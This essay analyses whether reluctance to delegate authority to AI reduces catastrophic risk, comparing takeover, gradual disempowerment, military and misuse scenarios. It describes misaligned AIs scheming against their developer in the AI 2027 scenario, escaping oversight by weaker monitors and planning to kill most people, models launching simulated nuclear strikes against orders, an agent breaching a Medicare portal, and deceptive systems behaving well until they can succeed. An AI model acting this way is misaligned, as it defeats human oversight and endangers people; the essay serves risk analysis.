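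Voters have more power, but they may have to use it early. In 1945, a strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers could disrupt the whole city because its buildings could not run without them. By 1963, automatic lifts had replaced most of the operators, and the same strike would have stopped far fewer buildings. People who wait until AI has taken over most work may find that withholding their labour no longer puts pressure on anyone.

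People who lose economic leverage may still keep political power. Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of state income. However, Norway still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, so its example does not show what would happen in a state that could do without them.

Voters would also have to notice what was happening. People opposed nuclear power after frightening accidents, whereas gradual disempowerment could come with rising incomes and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Voters could react to such figures before a crisis.

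Laws could tax AI revenue, stop AI systems from owning property or require that people make critical decisions. Kulveit and colleagues consider these mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may become more powerful than those with it.

How soon that happens depends on how much growth the rule gives up. If a restrictive country grows at rate *g₁* and a permissive one at *g₂*, the permissive country doubles its relative size in

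*ln 2 / ln((1 + g₂)/(1 + g₁))*

years. With growth rates of 2% and 5%, that takes 24 years. With 2% and 30%, it takes less than three. Falling behind does not force a country to give in, and much of Europe has kept GM crops out of its fields for decades. A country that feared invasion by a faster-growing neighbour would find it much harder to hold out.

Even complete reliance on AI might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues explain how each of these safeguards could weaken, but their historical analogies do not show that all of them would fail in every major country. Reluctance to delegate could plausibly stretch the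 process over decades, but it would prevent permanent disempowerment only if voters used that time to pass laws that other countries also adopted.

### Takeover from inside an AI developer

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, most of the public distrusts AI until late in 2027. By July of that year, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, the fictional leading developer, and 25% approve. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models for its own research. After a whistleblower reveals that one of them, Agent-4, may be working against its makers, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

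The public has no say over what OpenBrain does on its own computers. A committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In the version that ends in catastrophe, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the decision depends far more on those ten people than on public opinion.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario "AI 2027", Agent-4's authority is narrow in one sense, since it works mainly inside one company. But it designs its own successor and runs the company's cybersecurity. There are 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Weaker AI models do most of the monitoring, because people already needed several days to check one day of the previous model's work.

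Real developers have begun to give their models this kind of work, as Anthropic's estimates of Claude's share of its research show. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI taking over the research completely, with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. They think people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

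Few outsiders could stop a developer from giving AI agents broad authority inside its own company. Stix and Pistillo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and found little evidence of rules for that use. They examined more than 20 legal texts and argued that some could already cover it, depending on how courts and regulators read them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to customers. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has promised to share its models with British safety testers before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the testers never see the dangerous models.

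Some recent rules call for AI developers to report some information about internal use to regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among them. It recommends that developers also disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Such reports would give regulators a chance to object that customers do not get by refusing to buy a product.

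Public reluctance could matter more later in the scenario, although in the catastrophic version it fades by the end of 2027 as the economy booms. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains that the misaligned AIs spread from the company into government and then direct a rapid expansion of robots and factories. They wait until 2030 to kill most people so that they can first make sure they will survive without human help. By then, people who are "technically supposed to approve things" have little real power.

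A country that kept human workers in its factories and armed forces would make it harder for a misaligned AI to take control. Carlsmith thinks such a system could take over automated infrastructure more easily than infrastructure that needs human labour, although it might also get workers to cooperate by paying, deceiving or threatening them. According to AXRP, Lifland argues that a country that refused to put AI in charge would lose to one that did. His argument depends on AI delivering overwhelming economic and military gains within about two years. If the gains came more slowly, ordinary resistance to delegation would have much longer to take effect.

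A small group could also take control without any AI disobeying. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, researchers give the AI the goals they intend. One of the scenario's authors told Lawfare that the oversight committee then ends up in control, because it chooses those goals. Public distrust of AI agents would not stop such a group from using loyal ones.

### Military delegation

Many of the obstacles that slow delegation to AI in companies are weak or absent in the armed forces. An army does not lose customers when people distrust AI, and it does not need an insurer's approval to use it. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Secrecy also keeps voters from learning how much authority a system has. The remaining obstacles are mostly internal and include slow procurement, commanders' doubts and the laws of war.

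In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think armed forces will probably add the most advanced models to their existing command tools. One US programme aims to collect information from every part of the battlefield and use AI to help commanders interpret it. Its priorities include connecting the systems that carry nuclear orders. The programme does not let AI make nuclear decisions, but a leader who has ten minutes to respond to a reported attack may have little information besides the software's interpretation.

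Simulations give some reason to worry about that advice. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In a later experiment with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. The strikes were simulated and the models were well behind those of late 2026, so the results show a possible fault but not how often it would occur in a real command centre.

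Governments could agree to keep people in charge, but they would struggle to check that rivals complied. Fujimoto and Benz compare such an agreement with a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile and allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can detect whether a drone needs a person's approval for its next strike, and an army could change the software after the inspectors left.

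Hendrycks and colleagues add that a country may be unable to withdraw AI from its armed forces once its defence depends on AI. The reluctance that matters is therefore that of heads of government and senior officers before their country reaches that point. Even if they keep the final decision, they could have little effective control over it, as the argument over the US military's Maven system shows.

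### Deliberate misuse

Some people want an agent that nobody supervises. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it to cause harm. ChaosGPT achieved nothing, but they worry about what a more capable agent could do if told to survive and spread. It might steal money as North Korea's hackers do, rent computers, and copy itself to data centres around the world.

Public caution does not affect the people who would release a dangerous agent. Suppose that 100 million people can obtain one and that one in a million would release it. That makes 100 people, and there would still be 100 if half of the others decided that agents are too risky to use.

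Attackers may not need to delegate to AI agents. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can do severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy. A terrorist could ask an AI for advice and carry out every step personally. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could supply the expertise such groups lack.

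The safeguards that can stop misuse limit people's access to what they need to cause harm. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and keep the model's files secure, a laboratory that makes DNA to order can screen for known pathogens, and governments can track the sale of advanced chips. These safeguards could work even in a country where everyone trusted AI agents completely.

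The table sets out how the scenarios compare.

| Scenario | Who must grant authority | How much authority | What wider reluctance would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking by deployed systems | Some companies or governments, perhaps the least careful | Enough to do damage on a very large scale | Lowers the risk, though Carlsmith partly counts it already |
| Gradual disempowerment | Firms, consumers and officials in most large economies | A great deal of work; broad authority mainly in government | Could delay it for decades, and prevent it through law |
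| Takeover from inside a developer | The developer's leaders and a few officials; later, governments and armed forces | Control over AI research and security, then industry and weapons | Little at the start, more in the later stages |
| Control by a small group with loyal AI | The group itself | As much as it wants | Little, unless officials or soldiers refuse to cooperate |
| Military escalation | Political leaders and commanders | Possibly none beyond trusted advice | Little, unless leaders share it |
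| Deliberate misuse | The attacker | As much as the attacker wants, or none | Almost nothing |

### Ways friction can lower the risk

The main benefit of slow delegation is time. Public reluctance reduces developers' revenue, which can slow the development of even those models used only inside the lab. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so investors have to cover $5 billion. If reluctance halved the revenue, they would have to cover $22.5 billion. The actual effect is likely to be smaller, because many of the biggest buyers of AI are programmers and technology companies, who are among the least reluctant to delegate.

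Extra time to deal with a risk helps only if people use it to act. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change, where scientists made the first calculations in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and emissions were still rising half a century later. The extra time helped little because acting remained expensive and each country could leave it to others.

Slow delegation can also reveal faults while agents are still weak enough to correct. Carlsmith calls early signs of deception or unauthorised access "warning shots" and would prefer them to come as early as possible. There is some evidence that such warnings prompt a response. An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal led the Australian government to plan an AI safety regulator. Accidents also helped turn several countries against nuclear power.

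People receive these warnings only if they give agents something to do. For example, a company that lets an agent pay small invoices and reads the logs may find a fault before it becomes expensive. The warnings may become rarer as models get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system could behave well for years after deployment and turn against people only when some other disruption made success more likely.

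### Ways friction can raise the risk

Caution tends to hold back careful people more than careless ones. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment tax" for the extra burden of making a system safe, which puts whoever takes it on at a disadvantage. Agent users already show a similar pattern. Banks have to satisfy auditors and regulators, while enthusiasts, who had the fewest safeguards, were the first to grant the most authority. They quickly gave OpenClaw their email and files and installed add-ons that hardly anyone had vetted. Careless users may not dominate later, but much of the early experience with agents will come from them.

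Defenders can suffer from the same imbalance. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water companies sometimes leave known software flaws unpatched for years because they cannot interrupt service or the supplier has gone out of business. A utility that also refuses to let an agent install patches will stay exposed while attackers' agents search for flaws without waiting for approval. But letting an agent change a live power grid is also dangerous.

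Reluctance to delegate can also lead people to require approvals that protect nobody. People missed most of the disguised dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and participants in forecasting experiments were satisfied with control that barely changed the model's answers. An organisation that requires a signature on everything may feel safer than one that uses automatic spending limits but be less safe. The evidence for this problem is strong in ordinary work, but nobody has measured it for decisions that could cause a catastrophe.

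Barriers to giving AI agents broad authority may be most dangerous when they are removed all at once. Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, had long restricted payment for remote appointments. The government relaxed the rules during the pandemic, and by its own count remote visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020. Doctors still made the decisions, so this is evidence of how fast people can adopt a technology, not of their willingness to give it authority. But broad authority for agents could spread even faster, because many organisations already have agents and would only need to change a setting.

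A government facing a war or a wave of cyberattacks might give hundreds of AI systems greater authority within a week, with no record of how they behave when they have it. Faults shared by all of them could then appear at the same time. The risk is greatest where models can do much more than people let them do. Expanding their authority gradually and reversibly narrows that gap before an emergency, so it probably offers more protection than either refusing them authority altogether or trusting them immediately.

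### Whether the authors account for friction

Carlsmith says little about distrust when discussing the incentives premise, but he answers the objection in the claims that follow by allowing for regulation, liability and public backlash. A critic could still argue that his allowances are too small.

Kulveit and colleagues also answer it, more convincingly for jobs than for government. Competition gives each firm a reason to cut wages even if its customers dislike AI. But their argument also depends on competition defeating almost every country that writes human control into law, which is less clear. Evidence that people refuse to delegate should lower the probability of this scenario more than that of any other in the table.

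The first part of *AI 2027* does not depend on public trust, and it includes strong public hostility. The second part requires governments and armed forces to delegate, and depends on the claim that a race with China would overcome their doubts. A reader who expects slower economic gains or more stubborn officials has good reason to doubt the speed of the ending, but can still accept that a takeover could begin.

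Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to losing control of AI. In one, companies drift into dependence on AI because each step looks like a sensible saving. They say too little about the liability, auditing and cost of reorganisation that have slowed such steps so far. The other two routes, runaway AI research and an agent that someone releases on purpose, need the consent of very few people.

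Military escalation scenarios depend on how reluctant commanders are to delegate to AI, not on the views of shoppers or insurers, and there is little public evidence about how strong that reluctance is. Reluctance to delegate is irrelevant to scenarios of terrorism and other deliberate misuse. Critics of those scenarios have to show that attackers could not obtain a capable enough model, or could not use its help to build a working weapon.
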